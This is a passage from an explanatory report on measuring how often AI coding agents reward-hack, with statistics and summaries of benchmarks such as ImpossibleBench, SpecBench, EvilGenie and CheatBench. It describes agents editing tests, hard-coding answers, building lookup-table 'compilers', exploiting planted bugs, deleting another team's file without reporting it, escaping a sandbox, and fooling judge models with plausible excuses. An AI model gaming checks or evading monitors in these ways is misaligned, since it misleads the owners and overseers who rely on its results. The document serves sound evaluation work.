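Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision eventually becomes small. How soon depends heavily on k. A company can lose at most ρT, so, ignoring the unstated constant, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds k². With 10,000 sessions a month and monthly retraining, k is 10,000 and the bound becomes informative after 100 million sessions, or more than 800 years. With daily retraining, k is about 333 and that takes about 11 months. Actual losses could be far below the bound, but the calculation suggests that retraining "regularly" is not enough if the system makes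 thousands of decisions between updates.

Such a bound has been proved only for convex problems, where repeated small improvements lead to the best solution. Training a neural network isn't convex, but Christiano expects a similar result because whatever makes a good solution hard to find hinders both the faithful system and the unfaithful one.

The more serious limitation for reward hacking is that Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, one that scores each decision by its true value. He acknowledges this, and chose the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. If the company retrains its agent on the same four leap-year tests, it reinforces the hack. It has to retrain on something that exposes what those tests missed, such as held-out tests or the judgement of programmers who have used the code.

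A commenter on Christiano's post later claimed that existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. The commenter cited no experiments, and the hacks that METR recorded in 2025 are hard to reconcile with the claim, since many occurred on programming tasks where no single answer mattered much.

A narrow task can break the conditions in ways that are easy to miss because the task is small. An agent that repairs a database makes mostly trivial decisions, but one wrong deletion is permanent. An owner who rents a frozen model from a supplier may have to wait months for a corrected version, which makes k very large. A faulty function might cause no trouble until the next leap year, so nobody can feed the error back into training before then. Christiano warns that small decisions can still add up to great harm if people cannot understand what the system is doing, because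 the situation can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces". A feed that makes its readers slightly worse off with each ranking would be an example.

### What a clean test proves

An owner who has set a limit needs evidence that the system meets it. Suppose the company tests its agent n times and finds no hacks. The usual margin of error for a proportion p, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when p is zero, so relying on it would mean wrongly concluding from ten clean runs that the agent never hacks.

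A better method asks how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each run has probability r of containing a hack, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound, often called the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 10 in 100,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one of those runs contains a hack, the bound rises to about 16 in 100,000, and the company would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second hack, to bring it back below 10.

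Drug companies face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators require the rule for estimating how common such effects might be. It also notes the paradox that the rule can make an unseen effect look more common than it is. This can happen because the bound is the highest frequency the trial could not rule out, which can be high when the trial is small.

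A clean result also depends on how hard the checker looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded harms to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the checker finds only a share s of the hacks, the upper bound rises to 3/(s × n). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used assumptions of this kind to plan a search for faults in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them. They calculated that ruling out a fault rate of 5 percent would take about 75 clean records if human readers noticed 80 percent of faults, or about 120 if an AI scanner noticed half.

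They called these assumptions conservative, but some scanners did worse than assumed. The scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42 percent of the cases in which answers were accessible and 17 percent of those in which a tool had failed. With a scanner that detects only 17 percent of cases, ruling out a 5 percent rate would take about 350 clean records instead of 120.

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the company reaches 30,000 runs by repeating 30 programming jobs 1,000 times each. If none of the 30 jobs has a flawed test, the agent may never have faced a situation where hacking would help, and repeating the jobs cannot show what it would do in such a situation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that, in language-model tests generally, several answers to the same question are not independent. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about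 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the margin of error.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, a formula due to Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI tests:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of runs per job, and ρ (not the same as Christiano's ρ) measures how similar runs of the same job are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives a rough count of independent runs.

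| Jobs × runs of each | ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 × 1 | any | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000 × 10 | 0.1 | about 15,800 | 0.02% |
| 30 × 1,000 | 0.1 | about 300 | 1% |
| 30 × 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 10% |

With only 30 jobs, even mild similarity makes the bound a hundred times worse. ρ cannot be estimated from a test with no hacks, because every run has the same result. The company has to assume a value or estimate it from tests in which some hacks occurred. Until then, counting jobs is safer than counting runs.

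### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Most companies can't pay people to read 30,000 sessions, so they use a judge model. When hacks are rare, the judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. Suppose 0.1 percent of sessions contain a hack, and the judge flags 90 percent of the hacked sessions (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of the honest ones (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 sessions, the results would be:

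| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.09 percent of sessions, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only one flag in twelve is correct. A better judge would still raise many false flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. It notes that when 0.1 percent of views are violations, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half the flags wrong. For rare events, a judge's false alarms distort the measured rate much more than its misses do.

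The true rate can be recovered from the flags if both error rates are known. With p as the share of sessions flagged, s as the sensitivity and f as the false-positive rate,

p = s × r + f × (1 − r),

and solving for r gives

r = (p − f)/(s − f).

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1 percent. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges.

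It is exact when s and f are exact, but a small mistake in f can ruin the answer. If the company believes that f is 0.9 percent when it is really 1 percent, the corrected rate comes out at 0.21 percent, twice the truth. If it believes that f is 1.1 percent, the corrected rate is negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate, which in this notation is

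[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of sessions judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of honest and hacked sessions that people have labelled to measure the judge's errors. When hacks are rare, r² is tiny and (1 − r)² is nearly 1, so uncertainty about false alarms matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. To measure f to within a tenth of a percentage point, which is still as large as the rate the company is trying to estimate, people would have to label about 38,000 honest sessions.

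Having people read the flagged sessions takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 sessions and confirm 90 hacks. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 hacks, without needing f. The sensitivity still has to be measured, which is also difficult. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a usable estimate of it takes about 100 confirmed positives. That means reading about 1,000 records if one in ten is positive, or 100,000 if one in 1,000 is. They struggled to reach 100 positives even though they deliberately picked records that their scanners had flagged.

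Pinterest uses a similar method to save effort. It samples more heavily from content that looks risky, then weights each item to correct the imbalance, so the estimate still represents all views. A company could sample coding sessions this way, for instance by reading more of those in which the agent opened a test file.

The judge's error rates may also depend on which model it is judging. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes, if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026) tested that condition in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, one judge was barely better than chance at grading answers from Google's Gemma 3, but clearly better at grading those from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model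 was worse. An owner who compares an old agent with its replacement should therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the replacement.

### Why the rate can move after the test

If the company had done all this for a mechanical part, it would have a sound figure that it could use for years. A valve maker can test thousands of identical copies, and the next copy will wear out in much the same way under the same conditions. Hacking is more like a design fault in software, which doesn't develop through wear but causes a failure every time the right situation arises. For faults like that, IEC 61508 doesn't rely on a measured failure rate alone, and also requires evidence of how carefully people designed, tested and maintained the system.

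Retraining can abruptly change a model's rate of reward hacking, as it did in the Countdown-Code experiments. Testing last month's version may therefore be little help in predicting the rate for this month's, even if the supplier has kept the same model name.

Harder tasks and more search can raise the share of passing attempts that are hacks, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose every attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of being a hack that passes the tests. On an easy task, 90 percent of attempts pass without hacking, and on a hard one only 1 percent do. All other attempts fail. Hacks then make up about 0.1 percent of passing attempts on the easy task and about 9 percent on the hard one.

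| | Hacked results, one attempt | Hacked results, retrying until something passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy job | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Hard job | 0.1% | 9.1% |

With one attempt, the model submits a hack in one session in 1,000, on easy and hard jobs alike. If the company lets it retry until the tests pass, the rate on hard jobs rises ninetyfold, to about 9%, because the tests reject most attempts and honest passes are only ten times as common as hacks among the rest. A company that tested the agent on easy jobs and then gave it hard ones with unlimited retries would badly underestimate how often it would hack. The increase could be larger in practice, since a model may be more inclined to hack after several honest failures.

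### What would count as evidence of containment

Some limits are practical to test. If the company can accept two undetected severe cases a month, and its review catches 90 percent, then the hacking rate has to be below 0.2 percent. To show this with readers who notice 80 percent of hacks, the company needs about 1,900 sessions in which they find none, fewer than it runs in a week. The sessions should be a random sample of real work, with few repeated jobs, done by the version in use with its usual tools and number of retries. If the rate were still 2 percent, the readers would find about 30 hacks, so the test would be very unlikely to miss it.

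The company would have to repeat the test after retraining or a substantial change in the work. Between tests, reading about 190 random sessions a week would give the same readers a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hack if the rate returned to 2 percent. Complaints are a poor substitute for this sampling because a successful hack looks like finished work. Even on Pinterest, where users can see what they are reporting, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured share of views that went to violating content.

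For irreversible harm, counting clean runs is impractical. Demonstrating the limit of one hack in 1.2 million sessions would take about 3.6 million clean sessions, or 30 years of the company's work, and the agent would change within a year. It would be better to prove that the agent cannot cause the harm, either because it has no permission to delete records or because the company keeps a backup that the agent cannot reach. With a working backup, a deletion becomes an ordinary repair cost, and the company can again set a limit that a few thousand sessions could test.

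If the company also uses the model for other work, it needs a separate sample of that work, however clean the coding sessions are.

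## Building tests in which reward hacking can be counted

When hacking is rare, a random sample of real sessions contains few hacks, and people may disagree about which cases count. Researchers therefore build tasks that offer the agent a hack, which produces more hacks in fewer runs, and they decide in advance what counts as taking it.

The resulting rate measures how often the agent hacks when it has the opportunity. To estimate a rate for real work, the owner also needs to know what share of real jobs offer a similar opportunity. If an agent hacks half of the jobs that have contradictory tests, and one job in 100 has contradictory tests, those jobs add 0.5 percentage points to the overall hacking rate.

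It also matters whether an honest agent could have succeeded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes fabricating a result when no solution exists from taking a shortcut when an honest solution is available. A model that rarely does one may often do the other.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and corrupts their tests. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of single-file contest problems, and SWE-bench, where the agent has to fix real bugs in large open-source projects.

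Claude Sonnet 4 corrupted the tests in one of two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original check and added a second check requiring a different answer for the same input. For the leap-year function, a one-off test would require "yes" for 2023, and the conflicting tests would require both "yes" and "no".

A corrupted test is useless if a correct program can still pass it. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran every corrupted test on the known correct fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded the test if either passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off tests and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones, and 349 tasks remained in each version. They could not run this check on the 103 contest problems because those came without standard solutions.

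The agent receives the written specification and the tests, and can usually edit both the code and the tests. It is told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed. It can submit several times and sees which tests failed. Any run that passes counts as a hack, so the cheating rate is the pass rate, and nobody has to judge the code.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest problems. All the models in the study date from 2025, so these figures are less useful now than the procedure. Some of the hacks were familiar, such as editing the tests or counting calls to the function. In one task, where the tests required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 put the error code inside an object that compared as equal to any string.

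Small changes to the prompt could change the cheating rate a lot. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. Both prompts forbade editing the tests, but the strictest also told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code to pass. With that same prompt, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. On SWE-bench, tightening the prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. An owner who borrows this design should therefore run it with the prompt the agent will have in actual use.

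Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, uncorrupted tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop, but a model could still read the expected answers and write code to match them. Read-only tests therefore worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests.

In the main experiments, the agent kept receiving failure messages for a fixed number of turns, even though its instructions said to stop at a flawed test. When Zhong and colleagues let it end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's reward hacking rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' original reward hacking seems to have happened because they had no way to give up.

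The company that can accept hacks in 0.2 percent of its sessions would exceed that limit if more than about 1 session in 270 had contradictory tests and the agent hacked in 54 percent of those sessions. If the agent hacked in only 9 percent of them, the company could accept contradictory tests in about 1 session in 45. Both figures assume that the agent treats accidental contradictions the same way as planted ones.

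The design misses failed attempts to cheat, which get the same score as honest runs. It can also count runs that didn't cheat. When the tests were hidden, most of the few runs that passed seemed to have made the program more accommodating to unexpected inputs. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also object in *EvilGenie* that many of the counted hacks are corrections of a wrong test, which a user might welcome. That objection is fair if the agent reports the correction, although the agent has still disobeyed an instruction. It doesn't apply to hacks such as creating an object that equals every string.

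### Holding back some of the tests

Unlike tests built on impossible tasks, *SpecBench* uses programming tasks that an honest agent could finish. Its 30 tasks range from a 1,500-line parser for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The visible tests check the features in the specification one at a time, and the held-out tests use them together. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests, which shows that the task is possible.

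The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The C compiler task, for example, was to write a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can execute. It had 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones. In one run, a search procedure repeatedly prompted OpenAI's Codex agent for new versions and favoured those that passed more visible tests. Two of the versions were very different.

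| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

To make the lookup table, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored result. The search selected this version because it scored 97 and the genuine compiler scored 53, although only the genuine compiler could compile new programs.

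Interpreting the gap also requires the held-out score, because a compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some runs on this task did produce non-working programs with no gap.

The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The kernel is about 73 times as long as the parser, so the trend implies that its gap would be about 50 points larger. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the trend is a poor guide to any single job. Some of the individual gaps are also imprecise. The database task, for example, has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the gap by about 9 points.

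### When a gap is only a failure

*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as reward hacking. It argues that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a genuine solution would pass both sets. But a genuine attempt can still be incorrect. Making features work together is harder than making them work separately, so a mediocre programmer who wasn't trying to game the tests would probably show a gap too.

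The researchers' inspection supports this second explanation in most cases. They found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the features worked alone but not together, or the program missed unusual cases. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, and *SpecBench* acknowledges that this 65-point gap was not deliberate. Incompetence could also explain the larger gaps of weaker models, although these models might also take more shortcuts.

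The researchers then added combined-feature tests to the visible set. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work when the visible tests checked for it. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Adding tests evidently doesn't help much when the agent can't do the harder part.

The best evidence comes from a compiler that nobody had optimised against these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different set of tests that contained only valid C programs. It passed 97.8 percent of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of rejecting. *SpecBench* also counts this as reward hacking, but it looks more like misspecification, because the tests used to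 develop the compiler omitted a requirement that it then failed to meet.

So the benchmark measures the gap, not how often agents hack. The gap is the right measure for an owner deciding whether to trust a passing test report, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy, because a more capable model may fix a database whose features don't work together but might also write a better lookup table. Giving some agents the specification without the visible tests could help separate the causes. If their programs had the same gap, optimisation against the visible tests could not explain it.

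### Three detectors and a human reviewer

*EvilGenie* (revised 2026) compares ways to identify hacks on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The agent has ten minutes and a folder that holds the problem, an unfinished solution, the test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit all four. The researchers withhold 30 percent of the test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent.

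Three detectors then check for hacks. The first runs the withheld tests, the second flags any change to the test files, and the third is a judge model that reads the problem and the finished program. In the comparison of commercial coding agents, a person reviewed whatever the detectors flagged.

On nine of the problems the tests are flawed, usually because they accept only one of several correct answers. Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on four of those nine and on one of the other 145. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but both agents hard-coded answers far more often on the flawed problems. On impossible contest problems, by contrast, GPT-5 cheated about 0 percent of the time in a comparable set-up. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code a correct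 alternative answer than a wrong one. If so, an agent's rate on one flaw in a test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

The withheld tests detected hacks only roughly. Across three commercial agents, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed a withheld one. Seven of these were hacks, three were partial solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions passed all the tests, including the withheld ones. In other runs, Claude hard-coded only a few answers and still failed a visible test, so a researcher who examined only passing programs would have missed these attempts.

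Monitoring the test files mostly flagged harmless actions. Google's Gemini agent deleted the test script on 3.4 percent of the sound problems, but only after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The GPT-5 judge did much better. On the sound problems, it caught every confirmed case of reward hacking and wrongly flagged one program, so adding the withheld tests helped very little.

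*SpecBench*'s held-out tests exposed very large gaps because they check combinations that the visible tests leave out. Gabor and colleagues instead drew their held-out tests at random from the same list as the visible ones, so both sets had the same omissions. An owner who sets aside a third of an existing test file will catch a lookup table but probably not a weakness present throughout the file.

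The judge's success is uncertain because the comparison contained only 12 confirmed cases. GPT-5 missed two of them, both on a problem with an incorrect test. Two misses in 12 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent. The researchers also only spot-checked the programs that no detector had flagged, so the 12 could easily leave out a hack that every detector missed.

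Contest programs are short, too, which makes a trick easier to notice. Judge models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on impossible contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on impossible SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a judge missed, the task was to stop using an outdated database setting. Claude Opus 4.1 made its code prefer the outdated setting because the corrupted test required it, and the judge accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

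Partial solutions are harder to classify. Some programs search thoroughly when the input is small but return 0 when it is large, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this undesirable but not quite reward hacking, since it might be the best the agent could do. The GPT-5 judge marked 4.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as hacks, or 25.3 percent if partial solutions count. Readers therefore need to know whether a published rate includes partial solutions. An owner can reasonably judge a partial solution by whether the agent disclosed its limitation, since one with a note explaining when it fails is an honest failure.

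### Shortcuts planted in the data

In programming tasks, a system can hack by tampering with tests. In many other narrow jobs, the system learns to predict something from records, and the shortcut is in the records, as it was in the chest X-rays from different hospitals. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three artificial tasks of this sort. The agent writes a program that predicts a value in a table and tries to improve its score on a public test set. A shortcut raises the public score but doesn't work on a hidden set.

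In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer or a device, and the value to predict is

value = learnable signal + entity offset + noise.

The signal can be calculated from the other columns, but the offset is a random number fixed for each entity. Each accounts for about 40 percent of the variance, and noise accounts for the other 20. A model that learns only the signal leaves 60 percent of the variance unexplained. Each entity in the public test also has four rows in the training data, and a program that averages their values leaves only about 25 percent unexplained (20 from the noise in the test row and 5 from the averaged noise in the other four). The hidden set contains new entities, so the program has no training rows to average for them.

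In another task, every public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the remaining task, the labels are random, with even odds, so an honest agent should score about 50 percent accuracy.

Two judge models read the records of each run, including the hidden scores. Averaged over both judges, 57.1 percent of runs contained reward hacking, from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8 percent. By task, the rate was 82.5 percent with entities, 72.5 percent with near-copies and 16.3 percent with coin flips.

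It is debatable whether all of this is reward hacking. The judges had to count a submission as a hack if it deliberately used the shortcut, or if "ordinary optimization" had produced a program that did well on the public set and badly on the hidden set. This rule is demanding when programs can use the histories of particular entities, such as customers. A shop forecasting what its existing customers will spend should use each customer's history. The basic instructions asked for the lowest error and didn't mention that the program would have to work for new entities.

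The instructions forbade using the answers in the public test set for anything except scoring through the official program. On the coin-flip task, agents often read those answers anyway and used them to compare models. Prasad and colleagues told the judges not to count this alone as hacking if the submitted program did not contain the leak and scored near chance on the hidden set. Breaking an explicit rule was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be counted as a hacker. The judges disagreed most on this task, where one found hacking in 11.7 percent of runs and the other in 21.0 percent.

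In half of the runs, the prompt named duplication and entity overlap as invalid ways to raise the score. The hacking rate in those runs was still 54.0 percent, compared with 60.2 percent in the others, so unclear instructions can't explain most of the hacking. The agents' notes also support this conclusion. In 59 percent of the runs that both judges called hacks, the agent had identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

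People labelled only 31 runs to check the judges, and those runs were chosen mostly because they were difficult. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25 runs where that label was clear. The two judges agreed on 93.6 percent of all runs. Since both followed the same instructions, their agreement shows that they applied the rule consistently but doesn't show whether the rule was right.

### Alarms on planted hacks

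Software can count reward hacks if researchers plant ones it can recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to existing text games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, one planted file contains the answer. The files also include the game's source code, which has a planted bug that fills out any short guess with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can find a file with its opponent's private instructions and another that inserts text into what the opponent reads.

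An alarm records a hack when the agent opens the answer file, exploits the bug or interferes with the opponent's files. It needs no judge and always gives the same result for the same actions. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2 percent of three-game series were hacked, meaning that at least one game in the series was. The rate was 34.8 percent for the bugs and 3.8 percent for writing into the opponent's input. The share of individual games hacked could be anywhere from 5.7 percent, if each hacked series had one hacked game, to 17.2 percent, if all three were hacked.

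Because the researchers control the whole environment, they can change one feature at a time. Models generally hacked more as the games got harder, and less as the answer file got harder to find. Zhong and colleagues saw the opposite effect of difficulty, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible, because making a game harder lowers the chance of winning honestly, so a shortcut helps more. An impossible task can never be won honestly, so starting from a harder original task mainly makes the code more difficult to understand and therefore to cheat on.

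An alarm can show that the agent opened a file, but not why. The Wordle prompt says the agent has access to the user's files and doesn't forbid reading them, so an agent that opens them out of curiosity sets off the same alarm as one looking for the answer. A weak model might also trigger the bug by typing a short word by mistake. Roth and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they also found that models that had hacked one game almost always hacked again in later ones, which is hard to explain by curiosity or accident. In some runs, the model described the bug as an exploit before using it. A stricter alarm could go off only when the agent opens the file and then plays the answer in it.

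This design detects only the hacks that testers planted. In a METR test, o3 found the correct answer inside the running scoring program, a route the testers had not prepared. The design therefore works only if the original environment has no serious faults of its own, which the owner has to establish separately.

### Choosing a design for a particular job

Published rates of reward hacking come from other tasks, prompts and models, so an owner should copy the test procedure that fits the job rather than rely on the published rate. None of these designs suits a feed, because its owner has no exact specification to test against. When success is more clearly defined, the choice of design depends mainly on where a shortcut could arise.

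| Design | Narrow tasks it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Repairing code against tests, or other jobs where the agent should report that it cannot meet the stated requirements | Failed attempts to cheat, and hacks on jobs that can be done honestly |
| Held-out tests that combine features (*SpecBench*) | Building software with a full specification and many parts that must work together | Whether a failure was a hack or a mistake |
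| Judge model with human review (Gabor and colleagues) | Writing short programs in which a reader can see the trick | Hacks with a plausible excuse, especially in large projects |
| Shortcuts planted in data (Prasad and colleagues) | Forecasting, medical scoring and other predictions from past records, if the owner states which new cases the system must handle | Tampering with the scoring program, and rule-breaking that leaves no trace in the submitted program |
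| Planted files and bugs with alarms (Roth and colleagues) | Jobs with tools and fixed rules that the owner can simulate, such as data entry or a cooling controller in a model building | Hacks that nobody planted, and the difference between curiosity and cheating |

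## Reading the published rates for current models

Published hacking rates for the models of late 2026 range from under 1 percent to over 80 percent. Even within OpenAI's Astra models, the rate was 0.8 percent on one test and 48.2 percent on another. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that hacking is nearly solved or that it happens about half the time.

The lower figure comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security firm Gray Swan. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate on the tracker and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent.

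The higher Astra figure comes from CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. (A dataset for testing monitoring software has the same name.) *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines difficult assignments with opportunities to cheat, to study what agents do when honest work is hard. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the September 2026 version of Astra had the lowest rate of any model tested, at 48.2 percent. xAI's Grok 4.6 had the highest, at 81.5 percent.

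The two Astra rates are for different versions of the model, so the gap between them could come from the model as well as the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 allows a cleaner comparison. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that its rate is 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's tracker and 11 percent on CheatBench. Those rates differ by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 60 for Astra. OpenAI may have reduced hacking between versions, or the two tests' results may differ more for its models than for Anthropic's.

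### Three definitions of a hack

A third set of figures covers a much narrower range. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on offensive cybersecurity by having them attack simulated computer systems, under clear rules, to find hidden strings called flags. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

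The three tests count different things.

| Test | The agent's situation | What counts as a hack | Published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | 25 scenarios in 11 environments | Interfering with the scoring, meeting the goal in a self-defeating way, or overstepping a limit | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| CheatBench | Hard tasks in 10 categories, each with a ready-made answer within reach | Deliberately using the answer, although the instructions don't forbid it | 48.2% to 81.5% in September |
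| AISI's cyber tests | Hacking exercises with stated rules | Going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule | 7.8% to 14.1% |

Suppose the agent writing the leap-year function finds a colleague's finished version in the same folder and copies it. CheatBench would count that as a hack if the task was meant to test the agent's own work, but AISI would count it only if the rules had put the folder out of bounds. If the agent instead writes the function honestly but deletes a shared file to make room for it, CheatBench has no reason to count this, but Gray Swan might. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

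CheatBench's definition is the hardest to apply to ordinary work. A programmer who wants a working leap-year function may be happy for the agent to find and reuse an existing one. Infobae reports that the benchmark distinguishes finding a useful reference from deliberately using information that the agent should not use, but on a real job only the owner can say what the agent should not use. A high CheatBench rate is therefore a serious warning for someone who needs independent work, such as a second opinion on a diagnosis, but a weaker one for someone who needs only a correct result.

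None of the three rates reflects severity. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A simple count of hacked runs would give such an attack the same weight as deleting a colleague's file.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its monitor, a language model that reads the records of each run, may miss some cheating. That is correct if the monitor's misses outnumber its false alarms. Suppose it catches 80 percent of hacked runs and never flags an honest one. Then a measured rate of 7.8 percent means a true rate of about 9.8 percent. But if it also flags 3 percent of honest runs, the true rate is about 6.2 percent, below the measured one. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, so the first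 case is probably closer to the truth.

### How many runs are behind a rate

Faisal says GPT-6.2 Astra hacks in 0.8 percent of scenarios. This can't be literally true, because the tracker has 25 scenarios and one of them would be 4 percent. The tracker repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario has one variant, there are 125 runs, and one run is 0.8 percent. Some of the other published rates don't match a whole number of runs out of 125, so Gray Swan may drop some runs or use a weighted average. Even so, the lowest rate on the tracker probably depends on very few hacks.

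On the same assumption, the 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 is about five hacked runs. If two models were equally likely to hack and produced six hacks between them, a split of five to one or more uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. So the tracker gives little reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Claude Opus 5.5, but a very good reason to prefer either to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at least on jobs like those in the test.

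Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about the width expected from 125 independent runs. It therefore seems to cover chance variation between runs of the same scenarios, but an owner cares more about scenarios that Gray Swan didn't write. If all the repeats of each scenario turned out the same way, the test would contain only 25 independent observations. A model that never hacked in the test could then still hack in up to 11 percent of similar scenarios, using the same 95 percent bound as for clean runs.

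AISI's 475 runs per model allow finer distinctions. If the runs are independent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.4 for Mythos Preview, so the difference between them is probably real. Both margins would be wider if some of the runs repeat the same exercise.

### Which tasks go into the average

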